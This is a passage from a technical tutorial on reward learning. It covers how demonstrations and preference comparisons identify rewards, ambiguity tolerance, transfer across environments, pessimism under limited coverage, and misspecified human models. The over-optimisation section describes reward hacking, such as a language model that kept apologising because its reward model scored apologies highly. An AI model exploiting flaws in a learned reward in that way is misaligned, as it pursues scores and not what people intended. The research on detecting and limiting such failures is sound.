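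The formula also requires β. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scaling the reward has the same effect on noisy answers as changing the temperature. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, as it is with behaviour, but the ratios between reward gaps can still be identified. For example, the answers still show that the good route beats the poor one by twice as much as it beats the direct one.

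Using several labellers doesn't solve this. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that when each labeller's reliability (inverse temperature) is unknown, the likelihood depends only on the product of reliability and the difference in return. Suppose one labeller prefers the good route to the direct one 73% of the time and another does 95% of the time. The second is about three times as reliable, but the difference in return could be 1 with reliabilities of 1 and 3, or 10 with reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. If reliability can be negative, for labellers who systematically answer backwards, a difference of −1 fits as well. To rule that out, the researcher has to assume that a particular labeller is honest.

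All of this also assumes unlimited data, with enough comparisons of each pair to give an exact probability. With 100 answers about the good and poor roads, we can estimate the gap of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3. If the gap were 10, 100 answers would probably contain no mistakes, and we could tell only that the gap was large. We can measure large gaps in stages, by comparing each clip with a slightly better one and adding up the differences.

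*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for comparisons that record how strongly one trajectory is preferred to another. On trajectories linked by a chain of comparisons, the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant factor. The guarantee doesn't cover trajectories outside the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to extend the guarantee to all trajectories.

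### Labellers who never err

Even when a labeller compares all segments without error, the comparisons always leave the scale of the reward undetermined, and they can leave much more. Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity ranges from the scale alone to any change in the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. The environment determines where in this range the ambiguity falls.

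Comparisons leave the greatest possible ambiguity in the road map example. The junction road has a reward of 0, so adding it to a segment changes nothing, and the order of all the segments follows from 0 < poor < direct < good. Rewards of 1, 2 and 100 for the poor, direct and good roads would produce the same answers as the true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Skalse and colleagues' example of the least ambiguity has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. The labeller is indifferent between taking the first action twice and taking the second once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Nobody has yet worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for perfect comparisons of complete trajectories.

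A ranking of complete trajectories is enough to find the best course of action when the outcome of every action is certain, but not when outcomes depend on chance. During the roadworks, half of those who take the junction road reach the junction, so under the true rewards the road is worth 1.5 on average and a perfect traveller takes the direct road for 2. If the good road were worth 100, the junction road would be worth 50 on average and a perfect traveller would take it. A perfect labeller who compares finished trips gives the same answers in both cases, so here only behaviour distinguishes them.

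Knox and colleagues use a similar example to prove that perfect comparisons of outcomes can fail to identify the best policy. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either 11 or −10 at even odds, so the risky action is better on average. If winning gave 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better, but the labeller would still prefer winning to safety and safety to losing.

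Averaging the answers can even favour the action with the lower expected return. Suppose a gamble pays 11 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so its expected return is 2.2. A perfect labeller who compares single clips prefers a sure 2 in 80% of comparisons. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives an example of this problem and studies labellers who compare the average returns of whole batches of trajectories. In batches of five, the gamble has the higher average whenever it pays out at least once, so the labeller prefers it 67% of the time. How much better one policy must be before the answers favour it also depends on the link function, which turns a difference in return into the probability of a preference.

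Another solution is to offer the labeller a choice between the direct route for certain and a lottery that gives the good route with probability q and the poor route otherwise. Under the true rewards, the labeller is indifferent at q = 50%, but if the good route were worth 100, they would be indifferent at about 1%. Using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, Skalse and colleagues show that perfect preferences over all such lotteries determine the returns of complete trajectories up to a positive scale and an added constant. The reward itself is still determined only up to potential shaping with equal potentials at the starting states. Lotteries therefore provide cardinal information without requiring noise or a known β, but the labeller must weigh chances by expected return.

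### Allowing more than two answers

Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs of clips when the labeller couldn't choose between them. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat such pairs as evidence that two objectives, such as speed and safety, conflict. Their labeller can prefer the first trajectory, prefer the second, call them equal or call them incomparable. Each trajectory has a separate value for each objective. The chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and the chance of "incomparable" rises with the spread of those differences.

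Suppose the good route is 2 worse than the direct one for speed but 3 better for scenery. These differences sum to 1, and Drago and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied comparisons determine this sum for every pair. The comparisons determine the conflict between objectives only up to scale, so differences of −0.5 and 1.5, which also sum to 1, would fit the answers equally well if the labeller were more sensitive to conflict. With two objectives, the answers also can't show which is speed and which is scenery. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the conflicting part give the same answers.

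The extra answers therefore show that objectives conflict but do not fully identify those objectives. They also make inference harder. For a reward built from ten features, the comparisons must include at least 55 distinct feature differences, whereas ten can be enough with ordinary comparisons. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives, so an optimiser may stop at a poor fit. They give a method that avoids this problem for two objectives, and conjecture that having four possible answers limits how many objectives anyone can identify well.

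### Clips of equal length

The theorem that segment comparisons determine the whole reward relies on segments of different lengths. In the usual set-up, both clips in a pair have the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then raises both undiscounted returns by the same amount, and no answer changes. On the road map, adding −2 makes the direct route the best:

| Reward | Junction | Good | Poor | Direct | Return of good route | Return of direct route |
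|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| With −2 added to each step | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Behaviour and comparisons of single roads each rule out a mistake that the other allows. A traveller with these new rewards and β = 1 would take the direct route 71% of the time instead of 24%, so behaviour distinguishes the two rewards. Comparisons of single roads distinguish the true reward from the one with a potential of 5, which behaviour cannot do.

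Knox and colleagues illustrate the danger with a grid in which the machine receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments on grids where episodes could end early, learning from returns performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they corrected for this, with both simulated and human preferences. Adding a constant does no harm if every episode has the same length, and they suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

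We can also determine the constant by letting clips run past the end of a trip. Waiting at the exit has a reward of zero by definition, so the direct road followed by one step of waiting is a two-step clip with a return of 2. A labeller prefers the good route to this clip 73% of the time under the true reward, but 27% with −2 added to each road's reward. The waiting step has the same role as the empty segment in Skalse and colleagues' proof. This works only if the labeller also regards waiting as worth nothing.

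Comparisons between longer clips of equal length can leave more undetermined than a constant added to the reward. If the traveller alternates between towns and campsites, every two-night clip contains one of each, so adding 1 to the reward for towns and subtracting 1 from the reward for campsites changes none of the returns. Comparing one-night clips would reveal the change. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when clips have a minimum or maximum length.

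Single-step clips have a different weakness: they contain no information about the discount rate γ, because the return of one step is its immediate reward whatever γ is. Comparisons of single roads are therefore the same at γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, although at γ = 0.5 the good route is worth only 1.5 from the start and the direct route is better. Skalse and colleagues assume that the discount rate is known.

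### Responses to the same prompt

With language models, the labeller usually compares two responses to the same prompt, and each response counts as a single step. We can therefore add any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward without changing the labeller's choices, because f(x) cancels in the comparison, just as Z(x) does in direct preference optimisation. This makes the reward more ambiguous than if we could add only a single constant, because f can take a different value for every prompt.

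Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 7 and 6, and two answers to a mathematics question scores of 2 and 1. If both poems' scores were 5 lower, the scores would fit the comparisons within each pair just as well. The original scores therefore don't show that a model that wrote all four is better at poetry than at mathematics.

For a single response, f(x) doesn't affect training. It multiplies exp(r(x, y)/λ) for every response, and therefore Z(x), by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. In a conversation with several turns, the model's reply can influence what the user writes next. If a developer adds up the rewards for all the turns, a high f for some prompts will reward the model for steering the conversation towards them, even if no labeller wanted that.

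Zhu and colleagues make the reward identifiable by requiring the weights in their linear model to sum to zero, a convention that is not learned from the answers. They also note that their results extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would determine f up to one constant, although a labeller may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a proof. Even for a single prompt, their error bound covers only the features in which the compared responses differ. If both responses in every pair have the same length, the comparisons can't show how much the labeller cares about length.

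A Boltzmann-rational writer who demonstrates responses chooses among responses to a given prompt, as a labeller does, and so leaves the same f(x) undetermined. On the road map, comparisons are less ambiguous than behaviour because we can ask about pairs that no traveller ever chooses between, such as the junction road on its own and the direct road. If every question matches a choice that the demonstrator already faces, and the labeller and the demonstrator err in the same way, the answers determine no more about the reward than behaviour does. If the labeller never errs and judges only outcomes, the answers can determine less.

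## When does the remaining ambiguity do harm?

Ambiguity about a reward matters only if it changes the result of using that reward. Skalse and colleagues treat each use, or application, as a function g that maps a reward function to the output we want, such as an optimal policy. If f is the data source, the application is safe when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Every reward function consistent with the data then gives the same result as the true one. They call this property ambiguity tolerance.

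Data sources and applications are both functions of the reward, so we can place them in a single ordering from less to more ambiguous. An application tolerates the ambiguity of every source before it. Ambiguity also carries over to anything computed from an ambiguous object. If the action values Q leave too much undetermined for some purpose, so do any policy derived from them and demonstrations of that policy.

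Computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from is near the bottom of the ordering. It requires knowing only which action is best in each state, so it tolerates the ambiguity left by perfect demonstrators, noisy demonstrators, and noisy comparisons of segments or complete trajectories.

Comparisons by a labeller who never errs are the exception. They give only the order of the returns, which isn't enough to find the best action when outcomes are random, as in the earlier example where roadworks divert half of the travellers on the junction road.

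Tolerance also assumes that the machine finds the optimal policy. Suppose a perfect traveller always takes the good route, and a program explains this with the following rewards.

| | Junction road | Direct road | Good road | Poor road | Return of good route | Return of direct route | Return of poor route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

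Both rewards rank the good route first, but the fitted one ranks the other two in the wrong order. A learning algorithm that used the fitted reward and failed to find the good route would settle for the poor one. Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are best.

### Changing the environment

If the good road closes, even a perfect algorithm makes this mistake. Under the fitted reward, the detour over the poor road is worth 1 and the direct road is worth 0, so the machine takes the detour and gets a true return of 1 instead of 2.

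A noisy traveller would have prevented this, because they would take the direct route more often than the poor one, showing which is better. But noisy behaviour isn't enough to identify the better road during the roadworks. As we saw, it is consistent with a potential of 5 at the junction, which gives rewards of 5 for the junction road and −2 for the good road. The junction road then seems to be worth 5 − 1 = 4 during the roadworks, compared with 2 for the direct road.

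This is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping never changes the optimal policies in any environment. The theorem applies if only travellers who arrive at the junction receive the potential of 5. On the usual map everyone on the junction road arrives there, so the data can't show whether the 5 is for taking the road or for arriving. A program that assigns it to the road also gives it to diverted travellers, so the theorem doesn't apply.

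The next table shows whether unlimited data from the usual map guarantee the best route in each situation, assuming that each reward belongs to its road.

| Data from the usual map | Usual map | Good road closed | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrator | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy demonstrator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perfect comparisons of complete routes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Yes | Yes | No |
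| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The transfer theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general negative result about rewards that depend on the successor state, R(s, a, s′). Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities where the program learned the reward and τ₂ those where a machine will use it. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then there is a reward R₂, which differs from the true one only by redistribution over successor states, such that

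E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. If the data source can't detect redistribution, the data fit R₂ as well as the true reward.

The proof solves two linear equations. Suppose a road leads to one of two places with equal probability, and the first has a reward of 4 and the second a reward of 0. Behaviour determines only the average of 2, so any two rewards a and b that add up to 4 fit. In the new environment, the road leads to the first place with a probability of 60%, and the average becomes 0.6a + 0.4b, which can equal any number. For example, rewards of −508 and 512 fit the old behaviour but make the road worth −100 in the new environment, where its true value is 2.4.

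Such extreme numbers are easy to rule out by requiring every reward to lie between −10 and 10. The road's value in the new environment then lies between 0.4 and 3.6. That is a much better guarantee, but we still can't tell whether the road is better than one that always gives a reward of 2.

The theorem also requires that the reward be allowed to depend on the outcome, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute. The data must also not distinguish between outcomes, so the theorem applies to demonstrations but not to noisy comparisons of clips.

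Potential shaping can cause a similar problem when the discount rate changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that no model of behaviour invariant to potential shaping can guarantee transfer to a new discount rate. On the road map at γ = 0.5, the good route is truly worth 1.5 and the direct route 2. A potential of 5, which was harmless at γ = 1, makes the good route appear to be worth 5 − 1 = 4.

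Demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can restore the guarantee. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for this. It also gives a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single demonstrator to transfer to small changes in the transition probabilities.

Villin and colleagues ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. In a robotics laboratory, for example, changing the friction of an object is easier than having a skilled operator demonstrate the task again. For each environment, their method measures how strongly a change in each part of the reward would affect the demonstrator's behaviour.

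The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects each new demonstration in the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In environments outside the set, some error can remain however much data is collected. In experiments, the alternatives needed up to five times as many demonstrations to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's inverse temperature is known.

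### Limited data and coverage

So far we have assumed unlimited data. With a finite number of comparisons, some options may hardly appear in the data, and a machine that always chooses the option with the highest estimated reward is likely to choose one whose reward is overestimated.

Suppose a ferry offers a fourth route with a true return of 0. Labellers have compared the good and direct routes thousands of times, but only one labeller has compared the ferry with the direct route. With β = 1, that labeller prefers the ferry 12% of the time. If it does happen, the ferry has one win and no losses, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of its reward is as high as the program allows. The machine then always takes the ferry and loses 3. The expected loss is about 0.36, and further comparisons of the good and direct routes do not reduce it.

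Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however much data we collect. They construct a problem with four options where the policy that is greedy on the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. This doesn't contradict their earlier result that the error in the weights shrinks, because that result measures error mainly in directions the comparisons have tested.

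Their remedy is to choose policies pessimistically. The program constructs a confidence set around the maximum-likelihood weights, narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and wide in the others. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give it, then picks the policy with the highest score. Because the ferry appears in only one comparison, its score is very low, and the machine takes the good route. In the four-option problem, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy likewise improved, while the greedy one stayed poor.

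How well pessimism works depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons have tested the features of the best policy. The upper bound on the loss is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features, times a coefficient that grows as coverage worsens. The comparisons don't need to cover bad options. But if the ferry were the best route, a pessimistic machine would still avoid it after a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on coverage by more than a constant factor.

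They measure coverage relative to a reference option, because comparisons reveal only differences between options. Without a reference, a feature that all the responses share could make the coefficient arbitrarily large, even though that feature doesn't affect the choice. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

### Coverage of demonstrations

In a demonstration, the traveller's failure to take a route is evidence against it, provided the human model is right and the observer knows which routes were available. An unused road therefore doesn't cause the same problem as the ferry. The gaps are at places the traveller never reaches, such as the junction when the direct road gives 4. They do no harm while the machine starts where the traveller did and makes no mistakes, but they become harmful if a diversion takes it to the junction.

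A good demonstrator provides the coverage that pessimism needs most, since they spend their time doing what the best policy does. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for pessimism with demonstrations when people choose among whole trajectories and transitions are deterministic. It has the same form as the guarantee for comparisons, but with the number of possible trajectories as an extra factor, which also appears in their bound on the weights. They leave open the case where people choose one action at a time. Pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of every policy the machine might follow, but the data in that case provide bounds only on the action values of the optimal policy.

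### Choosing for the worst case

Pessimism deals with uncertainty that more data would reduce. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply a similar idea to the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data. They object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those consistent with the data, plan as if it were true, and don't estimate how large the resulting loss could be. Ambiguity tolerance doesn't give that estimate either, because an application counts as unsafe whether the possible loss is tiny or enormous.

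Their approach is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss, over all consistent rewards, is as small as possible:

minimise over π: [max over consistent R of (best attainable return under R − return of π under R)].

They call the resulting loss the uninformativeness of the data for the application. To calculate it for the roadworks, we can use a noisy traveller's usual behaviour as the data and assume that each reward belongs to a road and lies between −3 and 3. Under the rewards consistent with this behaviour, the junction road can be worth anything from 0.5 less to 1.5 more than the direct road.

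| Policy during the roadworks | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Always take the direct road | 1.5 |
| Always take the junction road | 0.5 |
| Take the junction road three times in four | 0.375 |

The last policy is the robust one, so the uninformativeness is 0.375. It isn't the best policy under the true reward, which is higher for the direct road. If 0.375 is too much to risk, we need more data. Enough noisy comparisons of the junction road with the direct road, each shown on its own, would reduce the uninformativeness to zero.

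Whether this minimisation can be solved efficiently depends on the application. Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm with guarantees for one family of problems, those that involve estimating how much better one policy is than another. Their experiment is only a proof of concept.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, predict what an AI system will do in a new environment by computing bounds that hold across all explanations consistent with its past behaviour. The observer can see the reward the system receives, but not its beliefs about cause and effect. In their example, a medical AI knows the effects of two treatments on its usual patients, then treats people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Depending on which beliefs consistent with the record it holds, the first treatment could seem better by up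 to 0.4 or the second by up to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer therefore can't rule out either choice, even assuming that the system always picks what it believes is best. In other cases the bounds are tight enough to rule out a decision, which could be useful if that decision is dangerous.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Errors in a learned reward do more harm the harder a machine optimises that reward. The more responses a language model generates before keeping the one with the highest score, the more likely it is that the reward model overestimates that response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the language model kept apologising and training collapsed.

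In 2023 Gao and colleagues measured this effect by letting a fixed reward model stand in for people. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the true reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons to this relationship. In their simplified model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the starting model is at most

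σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

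Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It explained 97–99% of the variation in the results across smaller reward models, whether or not the labels were noisy. Human labellers may be harder to fit, since their judgements need not follow any single reward.

Limiting the KL divergence helps because it keeps the language model near responses like those that people compared, where coverage is good. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, does not keep the model near those responses. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty was stable, every model with an entropy bonus over-optimised. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about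 as well without any bonus. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once and used another language model as the judge.

Developers can also build pessimism into the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that both standard RLHF and DPO treat the estimated reward as exact, and adds a pessimistic correction to DPO. Zhu and colleagues' confidence set is impractical for neural networks, so developers commonly use an ensemble of reward models instead. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score one response 5, 5 and −1, and all three score another 2.5, the first response has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum.

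An ensemble protects only against errors on which its members disagree. If every member assigns the potential of 5 to the junction road, they will all rank that road first during the roadworks, and taking the minimum will not change that. New comparisons of the machine's current behaviour can correct a shared error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each further round improves performance less than the last.

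## What must be assumed about a demonstrator?

The errors so far have come from ambiguity or too little data, in cases where the model of the human was right. But real people don't follow the model exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites a study that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. A mismatch between the assumed model and how the person really acts is called misspecification. The reward is usually the only unknown in the learner's model, so anything else that shapes a person's behaviour ends up in the inferred reward.

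The standard models assume five things about a demonstrator:

- The person plans to the end of the task.
- Their beliefs about where actions lead are correct.
- They discount later rewards at a rate the learner knows.
- They can carry out the actions they choose.
- The learner has correctly listed the options they had.

We can break these assumptions one at a time on the road map. The true rewards are 0 for the junction road, 2 for the direct road, 3 for the good road and 1 for the poor one. The traveller has these rewards and follows the maximum causal entropy rule with β = 1, apart from one fault in each case. The learner assumes there is no fault. In the first three rows, the learner is given the rewards of the other roads and solves for the reward of the junction road.

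| Assumption | The traveller's fault | Behaviour | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Looks only one road ahead | Takes the junction road 12% of the time instead of 76% | The junction road has a reward of −3.13 |
| Beliefs | Wrongly believes that roadworks divert half the traffic before the junction | Takes the junction road 39% of the time | The junction road has a reward of −1.56 |
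| Discounting | Discounts at γ = 0.5, while the learner assumes 1 | Takes the junction road 39% of the time | The junction road has a reward of −1.56 |
| Execution | Misses the turning for the good road half the time, without expecting to | Takes the poor road on 56% of visits to the junction | The poor road is worth 0.24 more than the good one |
| Options | Has never heard of the good road | Never takes the good road | The good road's reward is as low as the program allows |

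In the first row, the traveller avoids the junction road because the road itself has a reward of 0 and they don't think about what comes next. The learner assumes that they have thought ahead, so only a strong dislike of the road can explain the avoidance. Because the learner has recorded the traveller's mistake as a preference, a machine that plans with any of the first three inferred rewards repeats it, taking the direct road and getting a return of 2 instead of 3.

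### Beliefs, temptation and preferences

The second and third rows of the table show the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the record whether the traveller has heard a false rumour, is impatient or dislikes the junction road. The traveller could be rational in all three cases. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, a rational person maximises expected reward given their own beliefs, and someone who acts on a false rumour can do that perfectly.

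An economist who knew all the rewards could work out the belief instead. The log-odds of taking the junction road are −0.44, the direct road is worth 2 and the junction has a soft value of 3.13, so the traveller must think the chance of reaching the junction is (2 − 0.44)/3.13, or 50%. The study of tennis players inferred beliefs from known rewards in this way. If the belief and the junction road's reward are both unknown, any believed chance q fits the data if the reward is 1.56 − 3.13q. The usual assumption of rational expectations sets q to the true chance. When the rumour is false, this assumption gives the wrong reward, even though the model still fits the data perfectly. Telling the traveller that the road is clear and watching them again would show whether the rumour or a low reward had made them less likely to take the junction road.

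*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

The bias they studied is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 and one-day steps, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because a month's delay shrinks both amounts by the same factor.

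In Evans and colleagues' main example, a hungry person walks towards a vegetarian café and passes a doughnut shop. Suppose a doughnut is worth 2 and is two steps away, and the café is worth 5 and is five steps away. With k = 1, each option's score is its worth divided by one plus its distance in steps. At the start, the café scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and the doughnut 2/3 ≈ 0.67, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut scores 2 and the café, now three steps away, scores 5/4 = 1.25, so the person goes into the shop. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if they don't foresee this switch and sophisticated if they do. A sophisticated person may take a longer route that avoids the shop, since a six-step detour to the café scores 5/7 ≈ 0.71 at the start, which is still more than the doughnut's 0.67.

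The program assigns probabilities to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount steepness, noise and type of person (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), and updates them using the observed steps. In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and once took the detour and ate at the café. The program calculated a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A version that did not model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

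Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. A group of 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate information, gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who weren't told what the walker knew, wrote their own explanations. In this second group, false beliefs (such as thinking that a closed shop was open) and simple preferences rated more highly than temptation.

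Given the record of three meals, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is consistent with both the program's 59% and an even split. The walkers were fictional, so the test compares the program with other people's guesses about preferences. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

### Which errors a model survives

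Skalse and Abate examine which errors in a learner's model of the demonstrator are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data but assumes one human model while the demonstrator follows another. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Learner's model | Demonstrator has a different inverse temperature | Demonstrator errs in some other way, but takes the best action most often | Learner has the wrong discount rate or transition probabilities |
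|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | Ranks all policies correctly | Finds the optimal policies | No guarantee |
| Maximum causal entropy | Ranks all policies correctly | No general guarantee | No guarantee |

A wrong inverse temperature is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. The Boltzmann-rational model also tolerates many other kinds of noise. Suppose a traveller takes the better road 60% of the time at every fork, however much better it is. The learner infers that the two roads differ in value by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at every fork. The sizes of these differences are wrong, but the learner still identifies the best route.

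Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model finds the optimal policies for every possible reward only if the demonstrator takes each action sometimes and the best ones most often. The traveller who looks just one road ahead breaks this condition by taking the best first road only 12% of the time.

The two most common models both describe someone who mostly does what is best, but confusing them can also lead to the wrong policy. In the earlier case, with ten roads worth 3 each leading out of the junction, a Boltzmann-rational traveller compares 3 with the direct road's 2 and takes the junction road 73% of the time. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy uses the junction's soft value of 5.3 instead of 3, so it predicts that the traveller will take the junction road even more often. Because the observed 73% is lower than it predicts, the learner infers that the route through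 the junction is worth 1.3 less than the direct road and wrongly recommends the direct road.

### How large the reward error can become

The last column of the table doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that a discount rate close to the true one would lead to similar policies, but left the question open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, answered it using a measure of distance between reward functions. The measure first removes differences due to potential shaping and redistribution, then rescales both rewards to the same size. A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, which means they are nearly unrelated.

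They prove that if the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. Potential shaping causes this, as it did for transfer to a new discount rate. Suppose the traveller discounts at 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. A potential of x at the junction leaves the traveller's behaviour unchanged, but at a discount rate of 0.98 it makes the junction road look better by 0.99x − 0.98x = 0.01x. Since x can be any number, the junction road can look as good or as bad as we like.

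An error that large needs an enormous x. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, x can be at most about 10, and the junction road gains at most 0.1. This could still reverse the order of two nearly equal routes, but choosing the wrong one would lose little reward. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards for this reason, but warn that the restricted set must still include the true reward. Knowing the discount rate exactly is unrealistic, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

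The same result holds for the transition probabilities. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the walker behaves the same under either. If the learner assumes that the ground is firm, every step in its model goes straight, so stepping right is rewarded under the first reward and penalized under the second.

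Small changes in behaviour can be as damaging as wrong parameters. If two roads differ in reward by 0.02, a traveller with β = 1 takes the better one 50.5% of the time. If that falls by one percentage point, to 49.5%, the learner ranks the roads in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, including both noisy models in the table. Their measure assigns the reversal a distance of 1, although taking the worse road lowers the reward by only 0.02. Requiring a minimum size for the reward doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward as large as we like without affecting any choice.

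Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. Their first result is also negative. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a squared reward error of more than half the largest possible value. Their example is a person who is biased towards exactly the recorded actions and hardly ever takes similar ones, and they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

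For more natural behaviour, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · divergence between person and model.

This requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, and c measures the strength of that curvature. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, though they give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In small grid worlds and the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The same was true when they derived the bias from real human demonstrations.

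The bound is weaker when c is smaller. For a choice between two roads with β = 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the better road, so the factor 2/c is at least about 19 when the reward gap is 2 and at least about 44,000 when the gap is 10. The bound is therefore of little use for people who rarely make mistakes.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The two papers address different questions, and Hong and colleagues' bound seems more relevant when a few known features describe the reward and the demonstrations determine their weights. When the reward can take almost any form, as with a neural network, the worst case is a greater concern.

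### Options the person did not have

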